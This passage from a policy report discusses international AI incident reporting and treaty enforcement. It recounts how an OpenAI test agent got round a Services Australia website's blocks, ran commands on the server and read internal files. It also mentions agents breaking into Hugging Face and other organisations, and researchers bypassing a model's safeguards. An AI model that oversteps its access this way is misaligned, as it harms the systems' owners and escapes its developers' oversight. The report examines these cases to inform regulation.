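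Neither EU nor California law requires officials to notify a country affected by an AI incident. EU officials may share confidential reports with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, and California may pass reports to the federal government.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics.

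On 18 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a public website that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. At a press conference on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way round the blocks (Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026)). OpenAI said the model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" through the public interface, without an account or password. The model read internal files, then created a small test file on the server and read it back.

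That explanation comes from OpenAI's first notice to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The notice also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. According to both accounts, the model accessed no patient records. Early reports of any incident are likely to contain mistakes like this, so a reporting rule has to require updates as well as a first notice. The EU's code calls for an update at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.

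Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI began checking its earlier training runs for similar behaviour. It found the Medicare breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The same review found that models had also tried to obtain data from three other Australian agencies, with varying success.

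OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff opened the email 35 and a half hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and alerted the national cyber security centre. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

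Albanese complained about both the delay and the choice of mailbox. OpenAI accepted the criticism, writing in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), "We also should have handled our response better." But only part of the delay was a reporting failure. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach and 30 afterwards. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total to 57 days. Reducing it much further would require companies to notice sooner what their models are doing.

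Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)).

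### Which duties would have applied

Very few of the rules in the table apply to the Medicare breach. The dates below assume that OpenAI became aware of the breach on 11 August.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Latest date for a report if it had | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No. The model was not a high-risk system on the EU market | 26 August | An EU member state |
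| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Probably not. The model was internal, and the harm fell short of a serious incident | No fixed date | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful. "Serious cybersecurity breach" might fit, but the code covers models for the EU market | 16 August | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | No. Nobody was hurt, and the model evaded an Australian website's controls, not OpenAI's | 26 August | California |
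| New York, RAISE Act | No. It was not yet in effect, and its definition is similar | 14 August | New York |
| China's measures | No. They bind operators of networks in China | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The doubt about the EU rules arises because the Commission treats all work on a model, from the start of its main training run, as part of one lifecycle. If OpenAI built a product for Europe from the same run, the experimental version might count as the same model, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

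Even if every rule had applied, officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany would have known about the breach in August, but none of them would have had to tell the Australian government. Australian law did not help either. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report serious leaks of personal information that it holds, so the victim of a break-in has to make the report. In this case the victim did not know about the breach, and the government believes that the agent saw no personal information.

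It is unclear whether the breach was a crime (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*), although HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The OECD's terms do not clearly settle whether this case is an incident or a hazard. Unauthorised access to a government server looks like harm to property, but Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Officials might therefore classify the case differently, and whether it appeared in a database that counted only incidents would depend on who classified it.

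On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The main one, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour. Another covers near misses and suggests protecting developers who disclose them. Australia already has "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use information that victims of cyberattacks volunteer. The government also plans a new regulator with power to impose penalties. These proposals are not yet law. The review sets no reporting rule or start date, and the government expects to introduce its bill in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

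An Australian law would fix the problem for Australia, but the government would not learn from it what AI agents were doing elsewhere. Albanese said after his announcement that agents had accessed information they should not have seen in dozens of other cases, including on US government websites, and that he had not known about those cases when he spoke (FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*). He had spent that week at the UN arguing for international rules on AI without a list of the incidents that supported his case.

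### A danger without an incident

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from Washington, according to The Record, and confirmed that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public.

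No harm had occurred, so this was not an AI incident under any of the definitions above. It was not a near miss either, since no attack had come close to succeeding. It fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, though awkwardly, because nothing had gone wrong with the models, which had done difficult mathematics well. None of the six rules in the table required anyone to report it, even though the weaknesses could affect far more people than the Medicare breach did.

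The case also shows that wider and faster reporting is not always better. Services Australia could repair its server within days of learning about the flaw. Replacing an algorithm that banks, browsers and governments everywhere rely on takes years. Anyone who learns the method in the meantime could use it, so the companies had good reason to keep the details to a small group.

They had no agreed rule about who belongs in that group. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer algorithms. American agencies therefore had a head start, and Britain heard early because it is a close ally. There is no public sign that countries such as India, Brazil or China got any warning before the announcement, although their banks may depend on the same algorithms.

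Reporting a flaw to one government first can also give that government an advantage, because intelligence agencies collect undisclosed flaws in order to use them. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, and since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to a ministry within two days. Other governments might well wonder what the first recipient did with a report before anyone else learned of it.

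The joint statement did at least say that newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected, which was the only advice everybody could act on. A reporting agreement could build on that by giving every government the warning at the same time, but sharing the method only with those who could repair the flaw.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in September is the only one so far between governments that deals specifically with AI incidents, but very little about it is public. The White House fact sheet mentions a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" but does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's one-page statement also mentioned a communication mechanism but gave few details (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree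 to set up a new AI safety*). It was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government has published a contact point or a deadline, and Bessent's remarks in November did not make clear whether the channel was operating.

The best clue to its purpose is an American proposal that Stan reported from the talks before the summit, for an alert system covering AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that test, a breach like the Medicare one, whose direct consequences Albanese called minor, would probably not trigger an alert if it happened on a Chinese health website.

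Yet that may be the kind of event the channel is needed for. One of the first questions journalists asked Albanese was whether a state was behind the agent. Australia is an American ally and could call OpenAI's chief executive to find out. If Chinese officials found an American company's agent writing files to a ministry's server, they would have good reason to suspect American intelligence. An early message from Washington that a private company had lost control of a test would be valuable even if the damage was trivial.

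Earlier hotlines between the two countries give little reason to expect an answer. Their presidents have had a direct line since 1998 and their defence ministries since 2008. When an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

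The equipment worked on these occasions, but Chinese officials chose not to talk, partly because Beijing tends to treat communication as something it grants when relations are good. Some Chinese analysts also argue that hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China. The closest precedent in subject matter is a hotline for cybercrime cases, which Barack Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015 as part of a ministerial dialogue. That dialogue's replacement, set up in 2017, met only once.

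The United States and the Soviet Union did better with a narrower promise. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Officials then had a defined event to report and a duty to report it, so calling was no longer a political gesture. The AI channel does not yet have a defined event or a duty to report. The two countries in that channel also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which might cover military AI, but its text is not public.

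### Common forms and public databases

Governments could make incident reports comparable before they agree to exchange them. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include what happened and when, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what kind of system was involved. A country can add its own questions and still produce reports comparable with those of other countries.

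The framework provides a reporting form but does not say where to send it, require anyone to fill it in, or set a deadline. It also lets whoever completes the form judge how severe the incident was, and the Medicare case shows that two careful people could disagree about that. Still, a shared form would have been useful in September, when Australian officials had to work out from a short email what had happened and how much it mattered.

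The Paris Call, formally titled the Paris Declaration, covers more but does not require more. According to the Government of the Netherlands' text, the signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and "AI control" incidents and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm". That last phrase covers near misses and probably the cryptographic weaknesses too. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other.

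The commitments are much weaker than their scope suggests. The passage opens with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describes rapid alerts as essential. But the operative sentence only recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". A signatory could explore the question, decide against a mechanism and still have met its commitment. OpenAI signed the declaration and Australia did not, and the text would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government anything.

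For now, most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases that volunteers and researchers compile from news reports. People edit the entries in the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, while the OECD's monitor uses software to sort through news articles from around the world. Both are useful for studying patterns, such as which kinds of system fail most often. They cannot give early warning, because an event has to reach the press first. The Medicare breach, for example, became public 98 days after it happened. The databases also contain more incidents from countries with a free and active press, so a country with few entries may have few reporters rather than few incidents.

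### Why companies and governments hold back

A company that reports an incident to a foreign government may be giving it evidence of an offence. On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, he said his government would seek urgent advice on whether to refer it to the police. His government is now considering a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model. Such an offence should make developers more careful, but it would also give them a stronger reason not to report incidents.

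Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lawsuits, lost business and staff time, and that the chance of anyone else finding out is 5%. Staying silent is cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $200 million. If legal protection for prompt reports cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, the penalty needed would fall to $40 million. If victims also got better at detecting intrusions and the chance of exposure doubled, it would fall to $20 million. Penalties, legal protection and detection can therefore partly replace one another. In the Medicare case, the weak point was detection. Government systems missed the breach, and the Australian review had to consider why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

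Australia seems to want companies to report AI incidents to the government quickly. Those that fail to do so would face significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and HeadTopics reports that those that notify the government promptly can expect some protection.

Concern for reputation can discourage companies from reporting incidents or push them to report sooner. OpenAI suffered worldwide bad publicity after reporting a breach that nobody else had noticed, and a rival might conclude that it is wiser not to look for breaches. But most of the anger was about the delay. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He also said that OpenAI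 would support mandatory reporting. A leading company has a commercial reason to want that, because if every company has to report, no single one looks unusually accident-prone.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A useful report explains how an AI agent got into a system, and others could use that explanation to break in the same way until someone repairs the flaw. Reports also reveal what unreleased models can do, which competitors and rival governments would like to know. Both risks grow as more recipients get the reports.

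Governments also disagree about what counts as harm. The EU includes breaches of fundamental rights, while California covers only catastrophes and their warning signs. China's rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content, which can include political speech that other countries protect. No single list of reportable incidents could satisfy all three. The Paris Declaration's narrower category, serious cyber and control incidents, has a better chance of agreement, since hardly any government wants foreign AI agents running uncontrolled on its servers.

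Finally, a company that wants to warn a foreign government may not know whom to tell. This only partly excuses OpenAI. Australia's national cyber security centre takes reports at all hours, and Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics. But a start-up whose agent accidentally enters a Peruvian ministry's computer systems would struggle to find the right contact. A published list of contacts for each country would solve this problem at almost no cost.

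### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and air crashes

Governments have agreed to warn one another about other dangers that cross borders. The three best-known systems differ in what triggers a warning and who receives it.

| | Nuclear accidents | Outbreaks of disease | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Convention on Early Notification, 1986 | International Health Regulations, 2005 | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention |
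| Trigger | A release, actual or likely, that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | An event that meets two of four tests | An accident, or an incident that came close to one |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | Minimum delay |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | World Health Organization | States where the aircraft's owner, operator, designer and manufacturer are based; for larger aircraft, also the UN's aviation body |

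The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. Experts drafted the notification convention in under four weeks that summer, and it was in force by the end of October. States could act this quickly because Chernobyl had shown that they could not hide a large accident, since the wind would carry the evidence to their neighbours. The convention also imposed only a narrow duty. States had to tell others about an accident but did not have to close any reactors, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. The IAEA already existed to receive the reports. The United States and China both joined the convention.

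AI incidents lack that natural alarm. Services Australia overlooked traces of the intrusion on its own server, and a mathematical weakness leaves no traces. A state can also report only what it knows. Soviet officials ran the reactor at Chernobyl, but private companies run frontier models, so an AI convention would first need each party to make its developers report incidents domestically. The laws in California, New York and the EU require some of this reporting.

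The health regulations offer the most useful trigger for reporting. A state must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of spread abroad, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. For AI, the third criterion could be a significant risk of harm abroad. The Medicare breach would then meet two criteria, because it was unusual and crossed a border, though it would not count as serious. The cryptographic weaknesses would meet at least three. This test would have required reports of both events, while the AI laws, which mostly require reports only after harm occurs, covered neither.

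The SARS epidemic and the WHO's legal powers made the health regulations possible. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003 after China was slow to report it. The WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time, so governments can skip the slow process of ratification. No organisation has that power over AI. The regulations have also shown how a duty to report can fail. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects such treatment will be tempted to wait for more certainty before reporting.

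Aviation has the most developed system for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The American aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots did not trust a body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the regulator handed the scheme to the space agency NASA. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

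Airlines and governments had strong reasons to cooperate. Crashes are impossible to hide, pilots are aboard the aircraft they report on, and an airline that wants to fly abroad has to satisfy other countries. AI developers have less at stake personally, but like the airlines of 1974, they can miss a danger that another company has already found. OpenAI searched its old training runs only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and found the Australian breaches. After the same event, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites, Infobae reported. Both companies learned what to look for because the Hugging Face break-in had become public. If OpenAI had kept it quiet, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to check.

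## Enforcing rules across borders

OpenAI has customers in Australia, so it had good reason to answer the government's questions about the Medicare breach. A developer with no customers, staff or property there could have ignored them. People often confuse three enforcement problems: making a foreign company obey a national law, making a state keep a treaty it has joined, and persuading other states to join. A regulator can fine a company that sells in its market, but nobody can fine the United States or China, and a treaty does not bind states that haven't joined it.

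### How EU law applies to foreign developers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, under the clause quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A developer in California or Hangzhou that offers its model to French users therefore has the same duties as one in Paris.

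Developers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps the model's technical documentation and deals with the AI Office. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose a systemic risk. If a firm abroad builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model's developer normally remains responsible, as the law firm Freshfields explains. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the firm selling the product takes over the developer's duties.

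Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, order developers to reduce risks and commission independent evaluations, with access to a model's source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission can fine a developer just for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, Mondaq notes. The office starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office added 38 staff for this work, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported.

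The EU's ability to enforce its AI rules abroad depends on developers wanting European customers. Suppose a company has a turnover of $40 billion, of which $8 billion comes from the EU. The largest fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion, so the company would usually do better to pay it and comply than to leave the EU market. A company that earns nothing in Europe has no sales to lose there, and officials would struggle to collect a fine from it.

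Published weights are even harder to control. The Commission could order the developer of Heron, the hypothetical Chinese model from the section on registries, to withdraw it. The developer could take down the download page, but thousands of copies would stay on other people's computers. The act also excludes military and national-security uses, and it mostly doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research abroad.

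### The first test in Brussels

The Commission's first big case centres on the exclusion for research. During testing in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that officials were still assessing the replies.

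Lawyers doubt that the act applies. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found that the Commission's guidelines did little to explain developers' duties during that phase. The Commission seems to have two answers. One official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules do not cover testing but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources describe another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

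The official's theory doesn't fit the text of the act well. An agent that escapes has affected people in the EU, but nobody has supplied it to them commercially. The act does cover testing in "real world conditions", but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

The risk-assessment theory looks stronger, at least for a model that later went on sale in Europe, because the Commission's guidelines would count the testing as part of that model's lifecycle. It would not help with an experimental model its developer never released. If the companies win on this point, Europe's regulator will have little authority over frontier models until they become products, no matter how much damage they do before then.

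### Washington's response

Trump has accused the EU of aiming its digital laws at American firms and threatened to retaliate, as Free Malaysia Today's *EU hits Meta with antitrust probe over WhatsApp AI features* (2025) reported. In August 2025 he threatened countries that regulate or tax digital services with extra tariffs and with restrictions on American chips. That December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from the United States over his role in regulating online platforms.

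The threats have not stopped the Commission from fining big technology companies. According to AP, it imposed billions of euros in fines in the last week of July 2026, just before it gained its new powers over AI models. But those fines did not put Europe's supply of AI at risk. It would be harder for the Commission to fine, or remove from the market, a model that European businesses use every day and that the US government can also switch off.

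### When a state breaks a treaty

Treaties have no general enforcer. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that wins must turn to the UN Security Council for enforcement, where the United States and China each have a veto. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua asked the council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

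States mostly have to enforce agreements themselves, and the simplest response to a breach is to stop complying too. If one party to a two-state treaty seriously breaches it, the other may suspend or end it. The rules for treaties with many members are stricter, but any other party may suspend its own obligations if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Its drafters had disarmament in mind for this exception, and a limit on training compute would probably qualify. If China secretly exceeded the limit, the United States could resume training above it.

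Responses to treaty violations can be slow. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not leave it until 2019, five years later. If algorithms continued to improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 8,000-fold in that time.

A state can also take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be illegal, such as refusing to honour a trade commitment. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the other side complies. The World Trade Organization can formally authorise retaliation, as it did for Brazil in 2009 in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. The United States eventually paid Brazil $300 million to settle the case. The result is encouraging because Brazil has a much weaker economy, but the dispute took twelve years.

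A treaty can provide benefits that a country loses if it cheats. If China accepted a limit in exchange for chips, suppliers could deliver them in yearly instalments and stop after a breach. China would keep the chips it had already received, so the instalments would have to be small enough that the next one was always worth more than cheating.

An injured party can damage the offending state's reputation without losing anything itself. That damage matters to governments that expect to need other countries' trust. A government that expects superintelligence to end its need for other countries would care much less.

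Any compute treaty would also have to cover private companies, because international law does not usually hold a state responsible for what they do on their own initiative. The treaty would need to oblige each party to control its developers, so that a government that failed to prevent a secret training run would be in breach.

### If a lead cannot be reversed

All these remedies apply only after a breach. Some people argue that this makes them useless for frontier AI, because a state that cheats might gain a permanent lead. It could use advanced AI to build better AI, disable its rival's computers or win a war. Threats of tariffs or renewed competition would then no longer have any effect.

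The invented race with a 5% risk of disaster can show how much this matters. In the section on verification, a 7% yearly chance of discovery was enough to deter a secret racer. This version adds a chance, in each year the cheating goes undiscovered, that the cheat gains a permanent lead worth 100, and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly chance of a permanent lead if undiscovered | Yearly chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
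|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 65% |

In this example, cheating can still be deterred when a lead might become permanent, but good verification matters far more. If the yearly chance of a permanent lead is 20%, an inspectorate needs to be about six times as likely to catch a cheat as it would need to be if leads were always temporary.

The likelihood of a permanent lead is a matter of judgement. Leads in AI have so far lasted only months, by the estimates quoted earlier from Amodei and the MIRI draft treaty. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after 1945 and did not turn this into lasting control over the Soviet Union. These cases count against the argument, though neither involves a technology that speeds up its own development. If AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could matter much more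 than it does today.

A state that cheated would also usually start at a disadvantage, because it would have to train on hidden chips while its rival kept a much larger declared stock that the rival could put back to work within days of discovering the breach. A treaty that requires states to leave chips idle might therefore deter cheating better than one that requires them to destroy chips. But either side could also abandon the treaty and quickly restart its idle chips, and a government that fears this more than a secret programme would prefer to see the chips destroyed.

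### How the Montreal Protocol brought in outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful example of persuading states to join a treaty. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits much of this to the treaty's design, especially three of its features.

**Trade limits.** Parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs, the main chemicals it covered, from states outside the treaty, and later could not export to those states. The more countries joined, the more the limits hurt those outside. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for each member. With 20 members it loses 2, so it stays out. With 40 it loses 4, so it joins. Barrett argues that without the limits every state wanted to leave the effort to others, and that with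 them each wanted to join if enough others did. A state outside the treaty could avoid the limits by showing that it met the same standards, which made the limits harder to dismiss as protectionism.

The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, together representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A state that ratified early therefore did not have to worry about cutting its own production while its competitors carried on.

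China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, starting at $160 million over three years, with $80 million more if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

The United States was the protocol's strongest supporter because it stood to gain whatever other countries did, and treaty drafting cannot create that advantage. Barrett cites American estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefits to the United States of cutting its own would have been about $1.4 trillion. Its position matched the bottom row of the invented race, where restraint is best regardless of what the rival does. The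 present US administration sees AI quite differently.

### Whether chips or models could do the same job

Trade limits on AI could apply to chips, rented computing power or access to finished models. These limits differ mainly in how quickly a cut-off harms the target and what the target keeps afterwards.

| | Who can withhold it | When a cut-off hurts | What the outsider keeps | Main substitute |
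|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea together | Over years, as old chips fall behind | Every chip already delivered | Home-made or smuggled chips |
| Rented computing | Owners of data centres, many of them American | At once | Any model it has already trained | Chips at home |
| Access to a model run by its developer | The developer, if its government orders it | At once | Earlier answers, which it can use for distillation | Open-weight models |

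Rented computing looks like the best tool of the three. The supplier keeps the chips and can stop or restore the service within minutes, so a treaty could offer access as a reward without giving away anything permanent. However, states that fear a cut-off will not want to depend on rented computing, and China already has a large stock of its own computing power.

Any of these tools would work best on countries that buy AI from others, such as Brazil, Indonesia or most of Europe, and least well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it can no longer use that as a threat. The only countries that could cut off the United States are allies that depend on it for defence. The EU has some influence over American companies because they sell in the European market, but the US government has shown that it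 will defend them.

Requiring a minimum membership before a treaty takes effect would help more. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. If the treaty took effect once its members had two-thirds of that power, as the ozone rule might suggest, the United States would meet the condition alone. The threshold would have to be above 85% to require both countries. That would reassure each that it would not be bound without the other, but would also let either one block the treaty. The treaty banning all nuclear tests similarly requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

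Rich countries wanted the ozone treaty and paid poorer ones to join. With AI, the richest countries would give up the most, so payments would have to go to them, but no fund could compensate the United States for its lead. Payments could still bring in countries that might otherwise host hidden data centres.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast a country can withdraw access to a model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users'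 nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

The concern was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

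The episode only partly tests whether access can be used as leverage over other governments, because Washington did not ask them for anything and all the concessions came from the company. The order does show that a cut-off can take effect on the day a government decides on it, much faster than a ban on chips.

The order also hit American customers and close allies along with possible enemies, which shows how hard such an order is to target. Its legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had said in opinions going back to 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such use. One of Anthropic's customers sued. A treaty could solve both problems by defining who loses access and why, and by requiring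 developers to build the means to check.

The cut-off might not have denied an enemy much, either. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could discover the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but withholding a model is a strong threat only while no other model comes close to it, and the best models lose that lead within months.

The reaction in Europe suggests another drawback of cutting off access. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for less dependence on foreign technology. European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted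 joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Either course would make the next cut-off less effective, though Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen noted that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity to catch up soon.

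### The objection from countries with little computing power

According to the UN panel's figures, countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Many of them regard access to AI as the main issue. They can object that a limit on training would make the present distribution of computing power permanent, and that trade limits would punish them for staying out of a treaty about dangers they did not create. They would also suffer from a disaster, but they have almost no say in how the leading countries try to prevent one.

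A well-designed limit on training compute would hardly affect most countries now. Very few have a developer anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, and a hospital in Kenya can use a frontier model without training one. But a country that hopes to have a frontier developer in ten years would be giving up that hope.

Supporters of a treaty therefore propose to share the benefits, for example through a fund for computing power and training, or a guaranteed right to use the leading models. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund. The sums would have to be large to change the balance. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the world's stock, not counting the cost of buildings or electricity. The same money would go much further on access to existing models. Access would also be safer from the point of view of a treaty's drafters, since the developer would keep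 the weights.

It would be less attractive to the countries receiving it, especially after June. They would want a promise that nobody would cut them off unless an agreed procedure had found them in breach. The supplier would still be able to cut them off, but a government that did so without such a finding would be breaking a treaty, whereas Washington's action in June did not break one.

Poorer countries have secured a deal like this before, when they had something to withhold. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, because companies abroad were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later the organisation's members agreed that manufacturers using the samples would help pay for the sample-sharing system and set aside part of any pandemic vaccine. In AI, the countries with the most bargaining power may be those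 that own few chips themselves but have data centres full of foreign companies' chips. Malaysia and Singapore are examples, and inspectors could not account for the world's chips without their help.

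## Proposed routes to a binding agreement

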